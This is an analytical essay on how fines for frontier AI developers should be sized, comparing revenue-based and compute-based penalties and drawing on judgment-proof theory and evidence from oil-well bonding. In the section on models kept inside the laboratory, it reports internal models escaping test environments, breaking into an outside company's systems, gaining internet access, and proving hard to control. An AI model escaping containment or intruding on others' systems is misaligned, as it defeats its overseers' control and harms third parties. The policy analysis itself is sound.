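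OpenAI was once in a similar position. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Kahn (2023), in Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from company documents that OpenAI expected just under $30 million in revenue and a loss of about $545 million in 2022. It would have fallen below both California's $500 million revenue threshold and Anthropic's $1 billion spending threshold while holding what was probably the most capable language model in the world. The comparison is slightly unfair, since lawmakers chose those thresholds for a time when training costs far more. The case is good evidence that a developer can have a highly capable model well before it has much revenue, but it isn't evidence that serious harm can come that early, because GPT-4 caused no catastrophe.

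### A spending test with a revenue fine

Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating frontier developers can identify a high-risk laboratory with little revenue but fail to penalise it. Reflection's computing bill would probably put it above the framework's spending threshold of $1 billion a year, and SSI should exceed the threshold once it starts using Nvidia's money at scale.

Both developers would then have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. They would have to publish a report on those risks every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. But the penalty for skipping the tests would scale with revenue.

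A penalty of 10% of revenue, more than three times the European figure, would be only $6 million for a company with $60 million in sales. Reflection pays SpaceXAI that much every 29 hours. SSI would owe nothing because it has no revenue. Anthropic could owe $6.8 billion for the same omission, based on its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026.

The framework suggests other remedies. For example, if a developer skipped the required reports, an agency could stop it from deploying further models until it complied. That would matter a great deal to Reflection, which needs to release models to attract customers, as long as the agency acted before Reflection released the weights. It would matter less to SSI, which may not deploy a model for years. FutureSearch gives SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and thinks the most likely outcome, at 42%, is that SSI will show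 the public nothing before the end of 2028.

The mismatch between the spending test and the revenue-based penalty looks accidental. Anthropic presumably included the test to reach developers with little revenue, and then borrowed the penalty from laws written for companies with high sales.

### Large sales and no profit

Another weakness of a cap based on the preceding financial year is that it lags behind rapid revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026).

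Suppose, as a rough estimate, that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was four times its third-quarter figure, or $5.6 billion. A 3% fine decided in December 2026 could then be at most $168 million. The company takes in that much in less than a day at the latest quarter's rate.

A decision a month later, in 2027, could bring a much larger fine for the same breach. The growth rates in the Fortune report imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine will be $1.5 billion, nine times what it was a month earlier.

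Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover may not weaken deterrence much in practice. The European Commission's investigations of large companies usually take more than a year, so a developer that broke a rule today would expect the Commission to calculate the cap from a later and probably larger turnover. A fast-growing developer would even have a reason to admit a breach early, while the previous year's sales are still low. The lag matters more if sales fall, because the cap then stays high when the company can least afford a fine. Slow investigations also do not raise the cap for a laboratory that expects no sales for years.

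Revenue is also a poor measure of the money a developer has left after expenses. Anthropic had $17 billion in sales in the third quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Long-term contracts are expensive too. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, under an agreement that lasts until May 2029. Three months of those payments equal 22% of the quarter's revenue. According to Fortune, the filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

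A fine of $1.5 billion would be nearly three times the quarter's operating loss, but Anthropic might still be able to pay it. Losses do not always deter investors, and companies that investors believe in can raise money to cover a bill. In November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion, more than seven times the amount of such a fine, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

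A developer's ability to pay depends on its cash, its commitments and its investors' willingness to provide more money, and revenue measures none of these. Investors' willingness is the least reliable of the three, because a serious accident might end it just as the developer received its largest bills. This is one way a developer could go bankrupt without paying all it owes, a problem economists have studied in other dangerous industries.

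### Models that stay in the laboratory

A developer can also use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model earns nothing directly, although it may write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The danger to outsiders is lower in one way, because criminals cannot buy access. But the model may still escape the developer's control, thieves may steal it, and staff may misuse it.

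*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, describes a July incident in which OpenAI models under internal testing, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

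Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and both have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Their concerns are worth taking seriously, though outsiders cannot easily check them.

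Governments have sometimes lengthened the time between building a capable model and selling it widely. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. During such a period, a developer has a model that officials consider risky but has hardly begun to earn money from it.

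For a company like OpenAI, the risk from unsold models is mostly a problem of coverage. A percentage fine is based on the whole company's turnover, so a breach involving an unsold model can draw as large a fine as one involving its best-selling model, provided that the rule covers both. The EU AI Act does not cover both. Anthropic's framework would go further by requiring six-monthly risk reports to cover any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than the developer's public ones.

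A percentage fine also slightly discourages release. A release that adds $10 billion to annual sales raises the maximum European fine by $300 million. No developer would give up those sales for that reason alone, but the maximum doesn't rise if the developer keeps the model in-house and uses it to speed up its own research, which some AI researchers consider at least as dangerous as selling it.

The problem is worst when a developer has little revenue and uses its models internally. If SSI follows its original plan, its strongest model will exist only inside the company, where European law will not cover it, and a fine based on a percentage of revenue would be zero anyway. FutureSearch expects that outsiders would learn of a frontier-class model at SSI through leaks and expert assessments.

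### Models that developers give away

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it pays for the training and other companies collect much of the income. Thinking Machines published Inkling under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. Ghaffary reports that the company is not aiming to make money from the model. Customers who don't run Inkling themselves mostly use hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks, and FutureSearch notes that Thinking Machines keeps only a cut of what those companies charge. Customers with their own hardware can use the model for free.

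Other companies can also turn the weights into new products. Cognition, an American company that makes AI programming tools, trained its latest coding model on an open-weight base from Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Cognition's customers pay Cognition, so if a flaw in Moonshot's original model caused harm through that product, a fine based on Moonshot's turnover could leave out most of the sales involved.

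DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have all released models that compete with the best closed models on broad evaluations, mostly as open weights, according to the State of AI Report. All but Alibaba are specialist AI laboratories. Zhipu and another specialist, MiniMax, disclosed their accounts when they prepared to list their shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu's prospectus shows revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and a loss of 2.96 billion yuan. MiniMax took in $30.5 million that year and lost $465 million. Accounting charges on investors' shares inflate both losses, but each company spent more than six times its revenue on research alone.

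MiniMax and Zhipu have both grown since 2024, but their figures from that year fairly represent the finances an open-weight laboratory can have when it releases a strong model. Most of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer apps, and most of Zhipu's came from installing models on customers' own machines. Three per cent of MiniMax's 2024 revenue is about $900,000, so its maximum fine in Europe would be the fixed €15 million, more than half of that year's revenue.

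Alibaba also publishes the open-weight Qwen models, but it earned 996 billion yuan in revenue in the year to March 2025, largely from online shopping and cloud computing. Its maximum European fine on that turnover would be around €3.7 billion, about 250 times MiniMax's. Nothing about the models justifies a difference of that size. Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, is in a similar position. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes how it published a leading open-weight model along with the training data and recipes.

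Free models can increase such groups' other sales. People who download a Qwen model may rent Alibaba's servers to run it, and almost any popular open model increases demand for Nvidia's chips. Total turnover includes these sales, along with a great deal of revenue unrelated to the models. A specialist laboratory may have nothing else to sell, but releasing a model may still bring it reputation, recruits or investment. DeepSeek, for example, raised about $16 billion while saying that it would not go closed-source, according to FutureSearch.

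Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which makes these problems worse. If officials find a fault in a model that a developer serves from its own computers, the developer can repair it or switch it off. Once thousands of people have copied a set of weights, nobody can recall them, and users can often train away the safeguards. A later fine can deter future violations by that developer or others, but it cannot limit the harm from the model already in circulation. Rules for open weights therefore depend heavily on measures taken before release. In August 2026, however, the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, as FutureSearch notes in its forecasts for Reflection.

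Fines may also be difficult to collect. A laboratory in Beijing can publish weights on an international website without opening an office or a bank account in Europe. The Commission could still fine it, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the fine. European privacy regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and observed that fines from other countries had not changed its behaviour. A government can threaten to block a service sold by a foreign company, but that threat is weaker when the product is a file that anyone can copy.

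A fine is just as hard to collect from a company with no business or assets in Europe whether it is based on revenue or training costs. A high maximum fine can therefore overstate the threat to foreign open-weight developers. Alibaba, which has businesses and assets in many countries, faces a much more credible fine than a small competitor does.

### Capability and revenue at the top

A strong counterargument in defense of revenue-based rules is that the developers of the most capable models have enormous sales. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had tested, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Laboratories with little revenue are far behind. On the same firm's index, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 when the fifth-ranked model scored 54, and Inkling scores about 25. The leading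 open-weight model in FutureSearch's account, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scores 46, but it comes from Xiaomi, a phone and car maker with large sales.

The pattern exists because training a leading model requires computing power that costs billions of dollars a year, and customers are the most dependable source of that money. Better models then bring in more customers. SSI's $8 billion would pay for just over six months of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, and Anthropic has other suppliers. FutureSearch calls the capital, computing power and talent at the new laboratories "a tiny fraction" of what OpenAI and Anthropic have. It thinks that if transformative AI arrives on the leading companies' timetable, those companies will be the ones to build it.

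Its forecasts for individual laboratories are similarly sceptical. The median date for a frontier model is April 2031 at SSI, October 2031 at Reflection, January 2032 at Thinking Machines, and the second half of the 2030s at Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs. A large funding round shows that investors hope a laboratory will succeed, but is weak evidence that the laboratory has built anything dangerous. AMI Labs, for instance, is pursuing an alternative to language models because LeCun doubts that they will lead to human-level AI.

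Recent incidents also fit the reply. The unreleased models that worried employees in November belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two OpenAI incidents described above occurred at a company with very large sales. Developers may also feel the most pressure to cut corners when they are competing for customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists an "existential race to capture market share" among the forces that distort safety decisions in frontier AI. A fine that grows with sales at least counteracts that pressure where it is strongest.

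I take the reply's conclusion to be that, for the next year or so, a law covering only high-revenue developers would probably include those with the most capable models. The reply's weakness is that it relies on public rankings.

A laboratory that releases nothing cannot appear in the index, so SSI's absence is not evidence about what it has built, whereas Beam's score is evidence about Reflection.

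The forecasts are also less reassuring than their medians suggest. FutureSearch gives SSI about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027, and gives Thinking Machines and Reflection similar odds by the middle of 2028. On these forecasts, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds by mid-2028 is probably between 10% and 27%. It would be about 27% if their outcomes were independent, but cheaper training or a widely shared discovery would help all of them. These are one company's estimates, with ranges that span a decade or more. But a legislator who accepted them would be writing a law with a substantial chance of missing a frontier developer within two years.

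Rankings also compare models only with each other, not with any level of danger. Suppose that a model can help with serious cyberattacks once it scores 50. The leading developers, which have large revenues, safety teams and government scrutiny, reach that score first. An open-weight laboratory might reach it a year later, when its model ranks far below the leaders, and publish the weights. Its model could help an attacker as much as the earlier ones could.

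That year of delay would still be useful because software companies could use the stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a free tool to exploit them. The same capability might then do less damage once it became freely available. This works better for software than for biology, where a vaccine or a stockpile can take years to prepare. How much protection the delay gives is an empirical question that can't be answered by looking at a developer's revenue.

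## Why a firm with few assets is hard to deter

If a developer with $5 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm, it can lose at most $5 billion, and its victims bear the rest. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, even though it can pay part of what it owes. Because the firm cannot lose more than $5 billion, it has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount.

*The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) were among the first papers to analyse this effect. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company could lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not build, and then spend too little on running it safely.

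### The smaller of harm and assets

Suppose a firm spends x on care, such as testing a model or securing it against theft, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that causes harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x) × h, and the best level of care makes that sum as small as possible. But a firm with assets w can pay only the smaller of h and w. Even if the law makes it liable for all the harm, a firm that cares only about money will choose x to minimise

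x + p(x) × min(h, w).

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, proves that a firm takes too little care whenever its assets are worth less than the harm it would cause in an accident, and that the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes.

An example gives a sense of how large the effect can be. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how much a given amount of safety spending reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. Let

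p(x) = 0.10 × e^(−x/k), with k = $100 million and h = $100 billion.

Without any care, the chance of an accident is 10%. Each $100 million of care cuts the remaining risk by about 63%, so the first few hundred million dollars achieve the most. The firm keeps spending until another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. If L is the most it can lose, it spends

x = k × ln(0.10 × L/k),

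or nothing if the formula gives a negative number.

| Most the firm can lose | Spending on care | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (all the harm) | $461 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $300 million | 0.5% | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $161 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| $1 billion | Nothing | 10% | $10 billion |
| $15 million | Nothing | 10% | $10 billion |

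The firm with $5 billion in assets spends $300 million less on care than it should, which raises expected harm by $1.9 billion. For the firm with $1 billion, even the first dollar spent on care would reduce its expected losses by only a dollar, so it has no reason to spend anything on care.

The last row shows a firm whose only penalty is a $15 million fine, payable after an accident. This equals the EU AI Act's fixed maximum, although the EU fine is for breaking a rule, whether or not an accident occurs. Each dollar spent on care would reduce the firm's expected fine by at most 1.5 cents, so the firm would spend nothing on care unless the fine exceeded $1 billion.

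With this formula for p(x), the remaining risk is k/L for any firm that takes some care, so halving what a firm can lose doubles the risk. The amounts and this exact relationship depend on the formula, but Shavell's result that firms with fewer assets take less care assumes only that each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the one before.

Having few assets can also lead a firm to start a project that it should abandon. Suppose the firm with $1 billion expects to earn $300 million from training a model. Its own expected loss from an accident is $100 million, so it goes ahead. Even with the best level of care, the project would cost society $561 million in care and expected harm, almost twice what the firm would earn. With no care, the expected harm is $10 billion.

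### What a different penalty base can change

Once a fine for causing harm exceeds what a firm has to lose, increasing it doesn't deter the firm any further. The firm with $5 billion would spend $161 million on care whether the fine was $5 billion or $50 billion, and whether officials calculated it from revenue, training compute or the harm itself.

No fine can put more at risk than a company has to lose, but a new penalty base can still help if the old one produced a fine well below that limit. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), for example, has no sales, so calculating its fine from spending instead of revenue would put some money at risk.

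The form of liability also matters. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care, which costs $461 million in the example. Shavell points out that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its liability instead of just making an accident less likely. He credits Summers with analysing the point earlier. In the example, a firm would need more than about $37 billion in assets to take proper care under a negligence rule, compared with $100 billion under strict liability. A firm with $5 billion would take too little care under either rule, because spending $161 million on care and risking bankruptcy costs it $261 million in expectation, which is less than the $461 million for proper care.

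Act-based fines avoid much of the problem because a regulator can impose them before any accident, and any funded laboratory can easily afford a fine that exceeds the cost of routine compliance.

A firm's limited assets again weaken deterrence when a precaution is expensive and hard to check. Suppose a rule requires the firm with $1 billion to spend the full $461 million on care. Complying would cut the firm's own expected accident losses from $100 million to $1 million, so breaking the rule would save it about $362 million on balance. If regulators always caught the breach, a fine of $450 million would be enough to deter it. If they caught it 30% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion, which is more than the firm has, so better inspection would do more than a higher fine.

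### When poverty makes care cheaper

These calculations assume that taking care doesn't reduce the firm's assets. But safety work costs money, and T. Randolph Beard argued in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that this can push a poor firm towards more care. If an accident would take everything the firm has, its victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on care, so its limited assets act as a subsidy for care.

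In the example, the firm with $1 billion has a 10% chance of losing everything. A dollar spent on care costs its owners only about 90 cents, because there is a one-in-ten chance that they would have lost the dollar anyway. With that discount, the firm spends about $9 million instead of nothing, and the risk falls from 10% to about 9.2%. The improvement is small, and the firm still spends far less than the $461 million it ought to.

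The subsidy could in theory make a firm take too much care. Shavell agrees, but replies that the effect matters less the lower the probability of harm. At a 2% risk, the subsidy is worth about two cents on the dollar, and spending on care also leaves the firm with less to lose. The firm with $5 billion would spend about $160 million on care, almost exactly what it spent before. Trout adds that the subsidy applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that limits the damage. Beard's point is therefore correct, but the subsidy offers little protection against rare catastrophes.

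### Does a high valuation count?

A laboratory may have little cash and few sales but be worth a great deal to its owners. If an accident would destroy that value, the owners have a reason to prevent accidents even if victims could not collect any damages. Trout criticises the simple model for counting a firm's current assets but not its future profits. Shavell allows for this in a footnote, which says that a firm will generally take more care if it would also have to give up its gains from the activity after an accident.

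Suppose SSI still had all of the roughly $8 billion it has raised. If its owners considered only that money, they would spend $208 million on care in the example and leave a risk of 1.25%. If they expected an accident to wipe out the $32 billion at which investors valued the company in July, they would spend $347 million and leave a risk of about 0.3%.

A high valuation should therefore count as something to lose, but it also increases the reward for haste. Reflection AI's owners, for example, might gain $250 million by skipping a month of tests. If those tests would cut the chance of an accident by half a percentage point, and an accident would destroy the company's entire March valuation of $25 billion, testing would save the owners only $125 million in expectation, so they would do better to skip it. If the accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the same tests would prevent $500 million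 in expected harm.

Valuations can also fall, so a laboratory with six months of cash left and no prospect of another funding round has little to lose, even if investors valued it highly a year earlier. Its owners may even prefer a risky release that could save the company, because they would otherwise lose nearly everything.

The people who make safety decisions may not lose much either. A researcher whose employer fails can join a competitor, and Trout notes that California, where much of the industry works, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Founders with most of their wealth in the company have more at stake. But much of a laboratory's value lies in the skill of its staff, which victims can't collect as damages, so a valuation of $25 billion might deter an owner and still leave very little money for anyone the company harms.

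### Who gets paid when the money runs out

Even a bankrupt developer's remaining assets may go to other creditors. When a company liquidates under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, lenders with collateral generally have first claim on that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes, then ordinary creditors such as suppliers and victims seeking compensation. Section 726(a)(4) places fines, penalties and punitive damages behind all of these, except to the extent that they compensate for an actual financial loss. Only interest on claims and payments to shareholders rank lower.

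This ranking matters for AI developers because they promise suppliers so much money. Most of Anthropic's $895 billion in future spending commitments is for services it has not yet received, so it is not a debt today. But if the company went bankrupt and abandoned the contracts, suppliers could claim damages for their losses, minus what they could earn by selling the capacity to someone else.

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion left after paying its secured lenders and the costs of bankruptcy. Victims claim $100 billion, suppliers claim $60 billion for broken contracts, and a regulator has imposed a $1 billion fine. The victims and suppliers rank equally, ahead of the regulator, so each group receives 12.5 cents on the dollar. The victims get $12.5 billion, the suppliers $7.5 billion and the regulator nothing. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would have received the whole $20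 billion.

A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 and stays in business has more freedom to negotiate, but a creditor who rejects the plan must receive at least as much as in a liquidation. Regulators would still have a weak position. Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, says of environmental costs in such cases, "If the money is gone, the money is gone" (quoted in the firm's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve*, 2026).

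Fines rank low among an insolvent firm's debts, but this matters less to the owners than to the regulator. Shareholders come last, so once a firm's debts exceed its assets, they lose their investment no matter which creditor gets paid. The ranking does affect lenders. A bank with a first claim on a developer's chips has less reason to ask about its safety practices than a bank that would be paid after the victims. If the regulator wants to be paid, it should collect the fine while the developer is still solvent.

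### Evidence from hazardous industries

According to the theory, dangerous work will move towards firms with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this prediction in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), which Trout cites as strong evidence for the judgment-proof effect. They studied industries whose workers faced hazards that could cause disease many years later. A large company can protect its assets by leaving such work to a small, separate company, which will have little money when the claims arrive.

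Ringleb and Wiggins compared growth in the number of small firms across industries with different levels of hazard. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries may have gained small firms partly for other reasons. The evidence is also about how companies organise themselves, not how many accidents they cause.

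More recent data from the oil and gas industry show a similar movement. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells changed hands more often as they aged and earned less, and low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. The new owners produced similar amounts of oil and gas but were less likely to plug the wells at the end of their lives to prevent leaks. A technology group could similarly place its riskiest training runs in a thinly funded affiliate.

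The best evidence on what happens when small firms have to put more money at risk comes from Texas. A law passed there in June 2001 required all oil and gas producers to have financial backing for the damage they might leave behind. They could use cash or a bond, which is a guarantee that an insurer or bank will pay if the producer doesn't. An operator with one to ten wells needed a bond of $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. That was a modest amount, but many producers were tiny, and the smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year.

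*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the rule's effects using the gradual way Texas introduced it. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not yet need them. For other outcomes, such as accidents, the paper mainly compares the periods before and after the change.

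Many small producers left. The annual exit rate rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, according to estimates in Boomhower's online appendix. Of the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of firms also cut production by about 5% on average when they became subject to the rule. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

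Environmental results improved at the same time:

- Firms leaving the industry had abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule. Afterwards, they abandoned about three.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the fall was among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.
- Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%.

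The figures for abandoned wells and exits are the most convincing because the changes were sharp and concentrated among the firms the rule affected most. The estimate for violations is less precise. The blowout data cover whole states, and Boomhower could not reliably match accidents to individual firms, so the data cannot show that small drillers caused the improvement. However, Boomhower found that most of the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were procedural, so they are unlikely to explain the changes.

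Some of the benefit came from firms leaving the industry. The American Economic Association notes that those with the worst environmental records left. This fits the theory, since a firm that was profitable only by shifting its cleanup costs to others has no reason to continue once it must bear more of them.

The bonds achieved this while covering far less than the full cost of cleanup. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* gives typical plugging costs of $20,000 to $180,000 per well, while a $25,000 bond for ten wells provides $2,500 for each. States other than Texas also require too little. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging abandoned wells.

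The Texas results are good evidence that limited assets encourage risky behaviour, and that putting more of a firm's money at risk can reduce it. They are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in frontier AI. Texas had thousands of producers, and their wells leaked often enough for insurers and regulators to see which producers were careless. Frontier AI has perhaps a couple of dozen serious developers and no record of catastrophes to learn from.

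### Could each developer absorb $20 billion?

The number of AI developers that are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. In December 2025, Trout tested whether each developer could absorb a sudden liability of about $20 billion. Trout chose that amount because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company.

Trout judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily survive the cost of an accident, since each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value above $1 trillion. Start-ups such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic, which Trout credited with about $2 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of about $60 billion, probably would too, unless investors rescued it. OpenAI's position was unclear. It was valued at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars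 a year and would have needed investors to stay calm after an accident. Trout considered Elon Musk's xAI much safer financially than one would expect from its revenue, because it had a very rich backer and a valuable supercomputer.

Those figures date mostly from the first half of 2025. The late-2026 finances described in the previous section change the conclusion for Anthropic and OpenAI and strengthen it for xAI.

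| Developer | Trout's verdict | Main change since | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Could pay | None large enough to matter | Could pay |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Valuation up from $300 billion to a reported $1.25 trillion | Probably could pay |
| Anthropic | Probably not, without new investment | Annualised sales up from about $2 billion to $68 billion | Probably could pay |
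| xAI | More likely than other start-ups | Now part of SpaceX | Probably could pay, if SpaceX is liable |
| Smaller start-ups | Probably not | New laboratories with billions of dollars but few sales | Probably not |

A $20 billion liability would once have equaled almost 7% of OpenAI's value, but now it would equal 1.6%. In November the company reportedly raised more than half that amount in a single round. Even if an accident destroyed 90% of its valuation, the liability would equal only 16% of what remained, so existing investors might well put in more money rather than lose the company.

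Anthropic's case has changed even more. On Trout's figures, $20 billion was ten years of sales, but at the third-quarter rate it is less than four months. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, however, so it would have to pay from cash reserves or new investment, and a government might order it to withdraw its models while it was trying to raise the money. I expect it would still survive a $20 billion liability, but I am much less confident of this than I am for Alphabet.

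Whether victims could collect $20 billion in a claim against xAI now depends partly on company law. Its parent, SpaceX, could cover that sum with sixteen months of Anthropic's payments for computing power. But a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so victims might have to persuade a court to make an exception or show that SpaceX itself was at fault. The same question could arise for any developer that keeps its AI work in a separate subsidiary, including the technology giants that easily pass Trout's test.

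Start-ups still could not cover a liability of $20 billion, which is two and a half times all the money SSI has raised and more than four times what Reflection has raised. It is also 80% of Reflection's March valuation, so investors would have reason to rescue the company only if they thought the accident had barely damaged its prospects. DeepSeek, with about $16 billion, comes closer, but foreign victims could have as much trouble collecting from it as foreign regulators would. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, recommend treating a defendant's inability to pay separately from its chance of escaping a lawsuit, since a defendant who escapes may have plenty of money.

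Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main reason frontier developers take too little care, and that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence probably matter at least as much. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave no differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only a guess about two people, but it is a fair reminder that the model describes a firm that cares only about money.

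The conclusion is more convincing for a $20 billion accident than for a larger one. The amount insurers can cover doesn't show how much an AI catastrophe might cost. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and argues that no single AI firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe.

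A liability of $125 billion would equal 10% of OpenAI's valuation, before any fall in that valuation, and nearly two years of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI might be able to raise that much, but only if investors kept most of their confidence in it. Anthropic's ability to pay would be in serious doubt. The largest technology groups could probably pay over several years. A liability of $16 trillion would make every developer in the table judgment-proof, including Alphabet and Microsoft.

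## The case for fines linked to compute or research spending

A compute-linked penalty is a fine calculated from the cost or quantity of computing power used in training. There are two main reasons for it. First, developers have to pay for training before they have a model to sell, so the penalty would cover laboratories that a revenue-based fine would miss, including those with no customers and those that give their models away. Second, spending on training is closer to the source of the risk than revenue is. Training a frontier model from scratch has always taken a great deal of computing power, so a laboratory that buys very little of it is unlikely to have trained one.

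Suppose a laboratory with no sales spends $1 billion on a training run. The EU AI Act's fixed maximum fine would be about $17 million, while a fine of 10% of the run's cost would be $100 million. The laboratory no longer has the money it spent on training, so its past spending shows only that it could recently raise large sums. But a laboratory that could raise $1 billion for one run can probably raise a tenth of that for a fine.

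### California's 10% rule

California's legislature passed a penalty of this kind in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Under *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), the state's Attorney General could have sought a fine for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation.

The percentage fine was available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A developer that failed to publish its safety protocol or hire an auditor would have broken the law even if the failure caused no such harm or risk. In that case, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction but not the percentage fine. The penalty therefore fell between an act-based and a harm-based sanction. The Attorney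 General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

The bill based the cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid, and did not count salaries or data. A laboratory that owned its chips, or got them cheaply from an investor, would have faced the same maximum penalty as one that rented them at full price.

For example, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the bill's initial compute threshold, would take a single H100 chip about 69 million hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a similar chip. At that price, the run would cost between $104 million and $208 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be between $10.4 million and $20.8 million.

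The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if it passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation involving such a model was always above $10 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. It is unclear from the text whether the fine would then be based on the fine-tuning alone or on the original training as well. If it were based on the fine-tuning alone, the maximum could be as low as $1 million.

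An earlier draft applied the same two percentages to a wider base. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyses the March version, describes that base as the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. This could have included experiments and data as well as the training run.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, would have allowed fines of up to 5% of compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Developers could have been fined for breaking any of the bill's safety and transparency rules, whether or not harm followed. The fines would have been based on the total compute cost of all the frontier models the developer had trained, which the developer itself would have reported each year alongside an independent audit.

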